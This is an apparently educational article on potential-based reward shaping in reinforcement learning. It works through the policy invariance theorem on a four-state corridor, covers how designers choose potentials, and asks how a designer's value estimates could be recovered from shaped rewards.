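# What potential-based reward shaping reveals about the designer's value estimates

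## Reward shaping and the policy invariance theorem

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds rewards to those that define the task, so that the program gets some guidance before it has ever succeeded. The term comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons new movements by feeding them as they came closer and closer to the movement he wanted.

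Extra rewards can also spoil a task, because collecting them may yield more reward than doing what the designer intended. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a family of extra rewards that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state a number, called a potential, and the learner receives the change in potential (with a correction for delay) whenever it moves between states. Any potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In practice, designers usually base the potential on their own estimates of how valuable each state is, so the reward contains information about the designer as well as the task.

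### Tasks, policies and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for each transition and a discount factor. The learner takes an action a in state s, the process moves to state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the learner receives the reward R(s, a, s'). R is the task reward, which defines the task before anyone adds to it. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 after t steps counts as γᵗ.

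The running example is a corridor of four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4, with a terminal goal to the right of state 4. The episode (one run of the task) ends when the learner enters the goal. The actions are left, right and stay. They always work, except that going left in state 1 hits a wall and leaves the learner in state 1. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, all other transitions give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

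A policy is a rule for choosing actions, either one fixed action per state or a probability for each action. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected return when the learner starts in s and follows the policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the learner first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return from every state, and its values form the optimal value function, V*.

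In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go right in every state. Moving right from state 4 gives a reward of 1 immediately, so V*(4) = 1. Each earlier state is one step further from that reward, so discounting gives V*(3) = 0.9, V*(2) = 0.81 and V*(1) = 0.729. A step left delays the reward further, so it has a lower Q-value under the optimal policy than a step right.

| State | V* | Q for left | Q for stay | Q for right |
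|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A learner has to estimate the numbers in this table from experience. The corridor's reward is sparse, so the learner receives zero until it happens to enter the goal. With only four states, that happens soon enough. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey of shaping methods, describes a harder case, in which a robot arm registers success only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. A policy that picks actions at random may practically never complete that sequence, and without a success the learner has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add a shaping reward F. The learner trains on the shaped reward R' = R + F, while the designer still judges the result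 by R alone.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It received the reward whenever it was approaching the goal and lost nothing when moving away, so it could accumulate reward indefinitely without arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm also remarked that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle, which must have made circling easier to learn.

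*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of University of Toronto slides on the 1999 paper, gives a toy version. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. One step forward and one step back therefore total −2. Adding a bonus of 3 for every forward move raises that total to 1, so a learner that repeats the two steps for long enough will collect more reward than any learner that reaches the goal and stops.

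Discounting does not remove the problem. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.3 for each move to the right, including the move into the goal. A learner in state 4 can enter the goal, collect 1.3 and end the episode. Or it can move back and forth between states 3 and 4 forever, collecting 0.3 each time it returns to state 4. The first return is on its second move, so the loop is worth 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. The optimal policy for the shaped reward therefore never enters the goal. The same is true for any bonus above about 0.27.

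Later systems have shown the same fault. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the shaping reward made going in circles the optimal policy.

### The potential and the theorem

A potential Φ assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, and zero to terminal states. The shaping reward for a move from s to s' is

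F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The shaping reward does not depend on the action. A learner generally gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. Klassen repairs the toy bicycle example with potentials that rise by 3 from each state to the next. A forward move still earns the bonus of 3, but a backward move now loses an extra 3, so the rewards for the two steps again total −2, as in the original task. Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus had no matching penalty for moving back. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential.

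They proved that the shaped task and the original task have the same optimal policies for any potential, a property called policy invariance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the theorem's scope as MDPs with an infinite horizon or an absorbing state, which the process cannot leave. These conditions matter at the end of an episode, which is why terminal states have a potential of zero.

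One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give it in a few lines. Let the run visit the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the shaping rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against its counterpart in the third, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

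γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the run has ended in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it goes on forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The learner's choices cannot affect Φ(s₀), because they come after s₀. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the path.

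The cancellation holds on every single run, so it also holds on average, for good policies and bad ones alike. Take any policy, and write V and Q for its values under the task reward and V' and Q' for its values under the shaped reward. Then

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping shifts all Q-values in a given state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. An action's advantage, its Q-value minus the value of the state, does not change. Klassen also concludes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, because the difference in value between any two policies stays the same from every state.

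The second proof works one step at a time and never looks at a whole run. The optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')].

Here E is the average over the possible next states s', and the maximum runs over the actions a' in s'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the average, add γΦ(s') and take it away again, putting the negative copy inside the maximum. This is allowed because Φ(s') is the same for all a'. The result is

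Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms in the average are the shaped reward R', so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal Q-values of the shaped task. The same steps work for any policy, with the policy's average over a' in place of the maximum, and lead to the two identities above.

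Neither proof requires the potential to be sensible, as an example with an absurd one shows. Give state 2 of the corridor a potential of 5 and every other state zero. Moving from state 1 to state 2 now adds a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. But moving out of state 2 adds a penalty of 5, which is discounted to exactly 4.5 if the learner leaves on the next step. If the learner stays in state 2 to avoid that penalty, each step adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and an endless series of those also has a discounted total of −5. The Q-values in state 2 show how this affects the learner's choice.

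| Action in state 2 | Q under the task reward | Immediate shaping reward | Q under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.656 | −5 | −4.344 |
| Stay | 0.729 | −0.5 | −4.271 |
| Right | 0.81 | −5 | −4.19 |

Staying looks far better than going right if we consider only the next reward, but over the whole future it is worse by 0.081, the same margin as before shaping. Bahrpeyma makes the general point that single moves around a loop may well earn positive shaping rewards. The cancellation means that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

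### Why no other form is safe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive constant may lead to suboptimal policies, unless one assumes more about the underlying MDP. The appendix of *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, states this precisely. For any additive F that does not come from a potential, there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one.

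For any F that does not come from a potential, the theorem guarantees only that F changes the optimal policy in some task, so it may be harmless in a particular one. We can again derive an example from the corridor. If the bonus for moving right is lowered from 0.3 to 0.2, no potential produces it, because a zero reward for staying put would force Φ to be zero in every state, and moving right would then have to earn nothing as well. Yet the optimal policy is still to go right everywhere, since entering the goal from state 4 is worth 1.2 and endlessly stepping back and forth is worth only about 0.95. If the goal reward is 0.5 instead of 1, entering the goal is worth 0.7, and stepping back and forth is better. A designer therefore needs to know the goal reward to be sure the bonus is safe. Bahrpeyma accordingly warns against the common reading that every useful shaping signal must come from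 a potential.

The original proof that only potential-based shaping is safe assumes that the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might lead to any other. Real designers know more than this. In a grid, for example, they may be unsure where the walls are, but they know that the learner cannot jump from one corner to the other. Jenner and colleagues showed that such knowledge often does not make other forms of shaping safe. Their result assumes that whenever two different next states are possible from a state s, there are two different actions that could lead to them. Potential-based rewards are then still the only additive rewards that preserve the optimal policies for every task reward and all dynamics consistent with what the designer knows.

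The corridor meets their condition even when the designer knows its dynamics completely, because left, stay and right lead to different places wherever there is a choice of next state. Only knowledge of the task reward can make a bonus like 0.2 safe there. When the whole task is known, more changes are safe, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised all the transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies. A designer adding a shaping reward is seldom in that position, since someone who could already compute the solution would have little need for shaping. This largely explains the appeal of potentials, which are safe without that knowledge.

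Both halves of the theorem are about which policies are optimal. If one designer gives state 2 a potential of 5 and another gives it zero, their tasks have the same optimal policy, but their learners receive different rewards along the way and end up with different values for the same state. Klassen notes that a natural choice of potential is an approximation to V*, and with that choice the rewards reflect what the designer believes about the task. This raises the question of how much of that belief a learner could work out from its rewards.

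## How designers turn expectations into a potential

Policy invariance holds for any potential, so the theorem does not help a designer choose one. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended a potential close to the optimal value function V*. A designer who does not know V* can estimate it from other knowledge about the task, such as where the goal is, how reliably the learner moves and which steps must come before others. According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people craft the potential largely by hand from such knowledge in some large practical tasks.

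### Why V* makes a good potential

Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so choosing Φ = V* makes every state's optimal value zero in the shaped task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) recounts that Ng and colleagues considered V* an especially good choice for this reason. Klassen adds that learning would then be easy. A learner that starts with estimates of zero for every state already has the correct optimal values and only has to find out which actions achieve them.

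The immediate rewards also become more informative, as a short derivation shows. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is

E[R'(s, a, s')] = E[R(s, a, s') + γV*(s')] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage of the action under an optimal policy. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The learner can therefore find the best action by comparing average immediate rewards alone.

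In the corridor, moving left from state 3 to state 2 gives a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. Moving right from state 3 to state 4 gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The same calculation gives the other shaped rewards.

| State | Φ = V* | Reward for left | Reward for stay | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | −0.073 | −0.073 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.154 | −0.081 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.171 | −0.09 | 0 |
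| 4 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.1 | 0 |

A learner that tries each action once in each state, twelve tries in all, can determine the optimal policy from these rewards. Under the task reward alone, the immediate rewards from the same tries would identify the best action only in state 4.

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) measured this effect with the "reward horizon," the number of decisions a learner must make before it gets accurate feedback. If the horizon is one, a single transition gives enough feedback to choose the best action. They view shaping rewards as prior knowledge about which decisions are better, which shortens the horizon. They also built a learning algorithm for which the amount of experience needed grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. When an action's outcome is partly random,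 the learner still has to average over several tries, so their definition also limits how noisy the returns may be.

In practice the designer's estimate of V* will contain errors, and the question is how much they matter. Suppose the potential is V*(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the designer's error at state s. By the same derivation, the expected shaped reward is

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) + γE[e(s')] − e(s).

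The last term is the same for all actions in s, so the order of the actions changes only if the errors at the possible next states differ by enough to outweigh the difference between the advantages. The optimal shaped value of each state becomes −e(s), so the learner only has to learn the designer's errors.

For example, a designer might guess potentials of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the four states of the corridor. All four are too low by at least 0.1, but the errors are similar, so going right still has the highest immediate reward in every state. If the designer instead swaps the correct values of states 3 and 4, staying in state 3 gives a reward of −0.1 and going right gives −0.19, so the wrong action has the higher immediate reward.

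MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) explains that in a task of navigating to a goal, the designer does not need the exact value function, only a reasonable guess that states closer to the goal are more valuable. Ng and colleagues likewise thought that shaping could help even with a potential far from V*. But a good potential is not easy to find in every task, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) calls choosing one an open challenge.

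### The grid worlds of 1999

Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from knowledge of either distances or subgoals. They tested a distance-based potential in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. At each step, the learner chooses north, south, east or west. It moves in that direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

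The designers estimated that number from the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the learner and the goal. As Klassen explains, a learner that tries to move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 units of progress per step from most states. Dividing the distance by 0.8 therefore gives an estimate of the number of steps:

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal) / 0.8.

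The figure of 0.8 is exact in the interior of the grid if a random move is equally likely to go in each direction. Two of the four directions lead closer to the goal and two lead away from it, so the random moves cancel out on average. On the two edges that meet at the goal, only one direction leads closer. If a learner that hits a wall stays where it is, its average progress on those edges is 0.75, so Φ₀ is slightly too optimistic there.

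At a distance of 10, Φ₀ is −12.5, and one step closer it is −11.25. A successful step towards the goal therefore adds 1.25 in shaping reward and −1 in task reward. Averaging over the random moves gives the expected reward for each attempt in the interior. The last column is for half of Φ₀, which the experiments also used as a potential.

| Attempted move | Task reward | Shaped with Φ₀ | Shaped with 0.5Φ₀ |
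|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

With Φ₀, moving towards the goal has an expected reward of zero, which matches the advantage identity for a correct value estimate. The half-scale potential leaves half of each step's penalty in place and halves the gap between good and bad moves, but it still ranks the moves correctly after one step.

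For the subgoal-based potential, the designers added numbered flags to the grid. The learner has to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal, which makes five subgoals in all. The state also records how many of them the learner has completed. The rough potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of completed subgoals and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the five subgoals as equally long, and the 0.5 makes sense if the learner is on average halfway to the next one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. It does not change between flags, so it provides no information about which direction the next flag is in. The designers also tried a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

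Each of these potentials required its own facts and assumptions.

| Potential | What the designer had to know | What the designer assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Φ₀ | Positions of the learner and the goal, the reward of −1 per step, the 0.8 chance of success | The learner heads for the goal, nothing blocks the way and random moves cancel out |
| Grid, 0.5Φ₀ | The same facts | Half the estimated value is still enough guidance |
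| Flags, Φ₀ | The number of subgoals, how many the learner has completed, roughly how long the whole task takes | All subgoals take equally long and the learner is halfway to the next |
| Flags, Φ₁ | A more accurate estimate of the remaining steps | The finer estimate is correct |

The designer could write both formulas for Φ₀ without solving the task. The grid formula combines a distance with a success rate, and the flag formula combines a count with one guess about total length. Ng and colleagues reported that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Anyone who knew the formulas could also read the designer's assumptions from them, such as the belief that the flags are evenly spaced.

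### What people write as shaping rewards

The designers in these experiments were also the inventors of the method. Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied how other people put their knowledge into a learner. They recruited 48 computer science students with little practical experience of reinforcement learning and three experienced programmers. The participants worked on one of three tasks:

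- **Simple robotic soccer:** two players on an 8 × 8 grid compete for a ball.
- **Pursuit:** two predators chase a prey on a 20 × 20 grid.
- **Mario:** a character in the video game Super Mario Bros avoids enemies and gaps and collects coins.

Not all 51 participants wrote shaping rewards. The 16 students who worked on soccer received a ready-made potential-based reward for moving towards the goal when attacking and towards the opponent when defending. The other 32 students, half of them on Pursuit and half on Mario, wrote their own. They also tried two other methods: telling the learner which states to merge, and telling it which actions to treat as similar. They had up to 45 minutes for each method.

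In Pursuit, 14 of the 16 students rewarded the predators for moving towards the prey and discouraged all other moves. The other two also rewarded the predators for keeping apart, with mixed results. Fifteen of the 16 learners with shaping beat the baseline learner, which had no human guidance. Learners with shaping took about 45 turns on average to catch the prey during training, compared with about 144 for the baseline. After training, the figures were about 25 and 36. The students rated the mental demand of shaping at 44 out of 100, compared with 71 for defining similar actions.

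Mario was much harder. Eleven of the 16 students wrote shaping rewards that did not beat the baseline, and the other methods also mostly failed. Rewarding Mario for moving right, toward the princess, did not work well because he also has to avoid enemies and gaps. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspected that lack of time was the main cause. Mario is a more complex game, and each test took up to half a minute instead of a few seconds.

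The three experts had one task each and no time limit. Their ideas were similar to the students':

- The soccer expert rewarded moves towards the goal or the opponent, measured by Manhattan distance, in a potential-based form. The work took about half an hour.
- The Pursuit expert rewarded moves towards the prey and penalised all others. He spent about three hours and tried about a dozen functions, of which the first worked best.
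- The Mario expert rewarded moving right and keeping away from enemies and obstacles. He spent about two hours, and his first or second attempt was the best. The more time he put into improving the reward, the worse it became.

All three shaping rewards worked. In Mario, the expert's shaped learner outperformed all his other learners early in training. The students had failed at the same game, but each task had only one expert and the time limits differed, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of time.

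The study supports the view that people put rough beliefs about progress into shaping rewards. It is weaker evidence about potentials, because Rosenfeld and colleagues describe only the soccer rewards as potential-based. They also did not ask the participants to estimate values. Instead, they read the Pursuit students' code and tried to reconstruct the intentions behind it.

The Pursuit expert in the study used shaping rewards of only ±10⁻²², while catching the prey earned 1. These rewards are hard to interpret as value estimates, because he cannot have meant that a step towards the prey was worth so little. But if all Q-values start at zero, any difference is enough to put one action ahead of the others until the first catch. He expressed his belief about the direction through the sign of the reward and was free to choose its size.

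### Rescaling and shifting the numbers

Designers often choose the size of a potential for its effect on learning. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues distinguish the heuristic behind a potential from its scale. Both affect how fast the learner improves, and finding a suitable scale requires tuning. For example, the half-scale potential of 1999 came from the same estimate of the number of steps as Φ₀, but anyone who read it as a literal value estimate would conclude that its designers expected the task to take half as long.

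Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how scale and offset should depend on the learner. They considered a Q-learner, which keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every step. All its estimates start at the same number, Q₀. After the first try of an action, the learner compares R' + γQ₀ with its old estimate Q₀. The estimate therefore rises only if

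R' > (1 − γ)Q₀.

A learner that mostly picks the action with the highest estimate will repeat an action whose estimate has risen and avoid one whose estimate has fallen. Good moves should therefore have shaped rewards above this threshold, and bad moves below it.

Even V* can fail this test. Müller and Kudenko used Φ = V* in a 25 × 25 grid and varied only Q₀. With Q₀ = 1, every action initially looked worse after the learner tried it, so the learner had to try all the others. With Q₀ = −1, even bad actions could look better after a try, and the learner kept choosing them. It did not find a good policy within 100,000 steps in either case. With Q₀ = 0, it learned fast but took much longer to become stable. Müller and Kudenko report that Q₀ = 0.01 solved this problem because it was pessimistic about the optimal actions. That explanation fits a value just below zero better, since the optimal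 actions are worth exactly zero under this shaping.

Multiplying the potential by a larger number makes the differences between states larger, but there is a limit when the task ends at a goal. Moving into the goal should raise the learner's estimate, and ending the episode anywhere else should lower it. If the goal reward is r_g and every other step has a reward of r, these two conditions require

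r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_g − (1 − γ)Q₀.

In the corridor with Q₀ = 0, the potential must therefore lie between 0 and 1. If a designer multiplies V* by 10, state 4 has a potential of 10. Moving right into the goal then gives a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, while staying gives 9 − 10 = −1. Moving right is still better in the long run, by the same 0.1 as before, but after trying each action once the learner will prefer to stay.

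Adding a constant to the potential works differently. Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which changes the reward for each move between such states by exactly b. They then choose

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

so that the constant step reward and the starting estimate no longer affect which moves look good. The preferences between non-terminal states do not change, because all of them get the same addition.

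They also replaced the potential with an exponential function of it. With discounting, a small rise in a positive potential can produce a penalty. If γ is 0.9, for example, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 11 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. With the exponential function, a rise in the original potential multiplies the new one, so whether the shaping reward is positive depends only on the size of the rise. This also preserves the order of the states, but not the designer's original numbers.

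The experiments mostly confirmed the analysis. In a grid where only the goal had a reward, the learner found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting estimate. With a reward of −1 for every step, again only the matching value of b helped, but some runs converged very quickly and others not at all.

The cause was the large constant. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the matching b is 1, which lowers the potential of every non-terminal state by 20. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so ending an episode earned an extra reward of 20. The experiment also treated timeouts as endings, and some learners kept returning to places where an earlier episode had timed out.

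Müller and Kudenko also tested the shift b with a neural network in two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the learner keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns 1 per step. When b was zero or negative, it reliably learned faster and found a better policy than without shaping, while positive values ruined its performance. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. The learner solved this task reliably only when b was 0 or 1, and it found the best policies at 1. In both tasks, the best direction for the shift was opposite in sign to the step reward, as the formula implies.

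The shift in these experiments depends on the step reward and the learner's starting estimates, and does not express any belief about which states are good. Two designers with the same beliefs would therefore use different potentials if their learners started with different estimates.

### Potentials that measure something else

Many definitions don't require a potential to be a value estimate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which obtains potentials from a model that processes images and text, defines a potential as a heuristic for how good a state is. In tasks with a goal, this means how close the state is to the goal. Closeness can be measured in several ways. In a maze, for example, the shortest path may be much longer than the straight-line distance.

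A designer may also deliberately preserve only the order of the values. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines an idealised potential as f(V(s)), where f can be any increasing function. The potential rises while a proof is free of errors and drops sharply at the first mistake. Because the true V is unavailable, the paper uses this potential only as a guide to what the learning signal should look like. Someone who saw such a potential could infer which of two states the designer thought better, but would need to know f to infer by how much.

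In other cases, the potential doesn't even order states by their value. For Mountain Car, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Speed is useful because the car needs momentum to reach the top, but the car also has to slow down whenever it changes direction. A car that has just stopped high on the left slope has the lowest possible potential, although it is about to gain the speed it needs. Müller and Kudenko knew this and described the guidance as imperfect.

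Encouraging exploration is another reason for designers to choose potentials that differ from their value estimates. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes count-based shaping, which gives higher rewards for states that the learner has rarely visited. *medR* (2026), a paper on learning medical treatment policies from patient records, notes that researchers have also put such bonuses into potential-based form. A high potential may then mean only that a state is unfamiliar to the learner, and the designer may have no opinion about its value.

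*medR* uses potentials as indicators of a patient's health. Its original task bases reward only on mortality, and the paper questions whether that reward already defines ideal treatment. It therefore treats the potentials as part of the reward design. In *medR*, a high potential marks a healthier state as desirable in itself, whereas a designer who approximates V* uses the potential to predict how much task reward will follow.

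## Recovering the potential from the rewards

The learner receives the designer's potential only through rewards. How much of the potential someone could reconstruct depends on whether the learner receives the shaping reward F as a separate signal or only the sum R' = R + F. An ordinary Q-learner does not perform this reconstruction, so this section considers what someone could calculate if they had the learner's rewards, could tell the states apart and knew the discount factor.

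### When the shaping reward is visible

Suppose the designer of the corridor chooses potentials of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 for states 1 to 4. The last two equal the optimal values, but the first two are far below the correct 0.729 and 0.81. The formula F = 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s) then gives these shaping rewards:

| State | Φ | F for left | F for stay | F for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.027 | −0.027 | 0 |
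| 2 | 0.30 | −0.057 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.19 | −0.1 | −1 |

The simplest way to recover a potential is to stay put. The next state is then the same as the current one, so the shaping reward is

γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = (γ − 1)Φ(s).

The shaping reward for staying in state 2 is −0.03, and dividing it by γ − 1 = −0.1 gives Φ(2) = 0.30. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits every shaping reward between non-terminal states into the change in potential, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and a remainder, (γ − 1)Φ(s'). When the learner stays put, the change in potential is zero, so only the remainder is left.

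Some tasks have no action for staying in the same state, but a loop works as well. If the learner returns to s after n steps, the terms in between cancel and the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). Dividing this sum by γⁿ − 1 gives Φ(s). Going from state 2 to state 3 and back gives a sum of 0.51 + 0.9 × (−0.63) = −0.057, and dividing it by 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 gives 0.30 again.

On a path from s to a terminal state, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is −Φ(s), so recovering Φ(s) requires no division. On the path from state 2 through states 3 and 4 to the goal, the sum is 0.51 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.30.

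These answers must agree if F comes from a potential. Jenner and colleagues also proved the reverse. If, for every starting state, all infinite paths from that state have the same discounted sum, then some bounded potential produces the reward. The learner can therefore test whether an extra reward is potential-based. The earlier bonus of 0.2 for moving right, for example, fails this test.

If the task is finite and γ is below 1, one observed transition out of every non-terminal state is enough to recover the potential. Suppose two different potentials gave the same shaping rewards on those transitions, and let D(s) be the difference between them. Then D(s) = γD(s') on each transition. At the state where D is largest in absolute value, |D(s)| is therefore at most γ|D(s)|, which is possible only if D is zero everywhere. So the potential is unique, and the learner can find it by solving a system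 of linear equations, one per state. The same argument works if the learner knows only the average shaping reward of one action in each state, with D(s') replaced by its average.

With γ = 1, the equation becomes D(s) = D(s'). Staying in a state earns no shaping reward, and the shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero. Adding the same constant to the potentials of all connected states leaves the rewards unchanged, so a learner can recover only differences in potential. The exception is when one of those states is terminal, because its potential is fixed at zero. In the 1999 paper's undiscounted grid worlds, each step would therefore give a learner the difference in potential between two states, but the learner would have to reach the goal to work out the potentials themselves.

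### When the learner sees only the sum

Most learners receive only R'. In the corridor, R' differs from the table of shaping rewards only for the step into the goal, where R' is 1 − 1 = 0 because the shaping reward cancels the task reward.

The learner now has to divide each reward into two parts, and there are infinitely many ways to do it. Write F(Φ) for the shaping reward that a potential Φ produces. Because F(Φ + Ψ) = F(Φ) + F(Ψ), any function Ψ that is zero at terminal states can move from one part to the other:

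R + F(Φ) = (R − F(Ψ)) + F(Φ + Ψ).

For every potential, some task reward fits the data, so the task reward is what Skalse and colleagues call partially identifiable. The next table shows three possible splits of the corridor's rewards and the task reward each implies for two of the moves.

| Split | Potentials of states 1 to 4 | Task reward for moving from 2 to 3 | Task reward for entering the goal |
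|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's | 0.27, 0.30, 0.90, 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| No shaping | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Correct values for the original task | 0.729, 0.81, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.51 | 1 |

More data from the corridor cannot show which of these splits is correct, because they give the same reward for every transition. They also have the same optimal policy.

The difference V* − Φ is nevertheless the same in all of them, because moving Ψ from one part to the other adds Ψ to both the potential and the optimal values of the task reward. This difference equals the optimal value of the state under R'. In the corridor, it is 0.459, 0.51, 0 and 0. By this derivation, someone who can solve the shaped task learns how far the potential lies below the optimal values, without learning either of them.

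### Knowing the task reward, or part of it

Anyone who knows R can subtract it from R' to get the shaping reward, which reduces the problem to the easier case. They only need to know R for one action in each state, because the uniqueness argument uses no others. In the corridor, it is enough to know that the task gives no reward for staying. The −0.03 for staying in state 2 must then come from shaping.

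Economists make a similar assumption when they infer people's preferences from their choices. In each state, they fix the reward of one action in advance. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this the anchor-action assumption and credits its use to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Because the economists see only choices, not rewards, they must first infer how much better one action is than another. They then solve an equation of the same form as the one for Φ.

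The lecture note describes the assumption as a normalisation, since it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is enough for explaining behaviour, but an analyst trying to recover the designer's actual potential is relying on a factual claim that can be wrong. If the reward for staying in the corridor is −0.01 per step before shaping and the analyst assumes it is zero, all four potentials come out 0.1 too high.

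Other normalisations have the same limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses one to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Jenner and colleagues choose the reward with zero divergence, a quantity they adapted from vector calculus. Both rules give a unique answer, but the designer's split need not satisfy either.

### Task rewards only at the goal

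Many tasks give no reward until the learner reaches a goal. A learner that knows this can treat every reward before the goal as pure shaping. In the corridor, this covers eleven of the twelve transitions, and staying once in each state reveals all four potentials. The learner can then calculate the task reward for reaching the goal. The total reward for entering the goal is 0 and Φ(4) is 1.00, so the task reward must be 1.

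This calculation depends on loops, counting a stay as a loop of one step. A learner that could only move right would have four rewards from which to find five unknowns, the four potentials and the goal reward. Adding 0.5 to the goal reward and half of V* to the potential would leave all four rewards unchanged. The same is true for an efficient learner that could turn back but never does. With γ = 1, the rewards around a loop sum to zero, so loops do not help, and only knowledge of the goal reward can fix the level of the potential.

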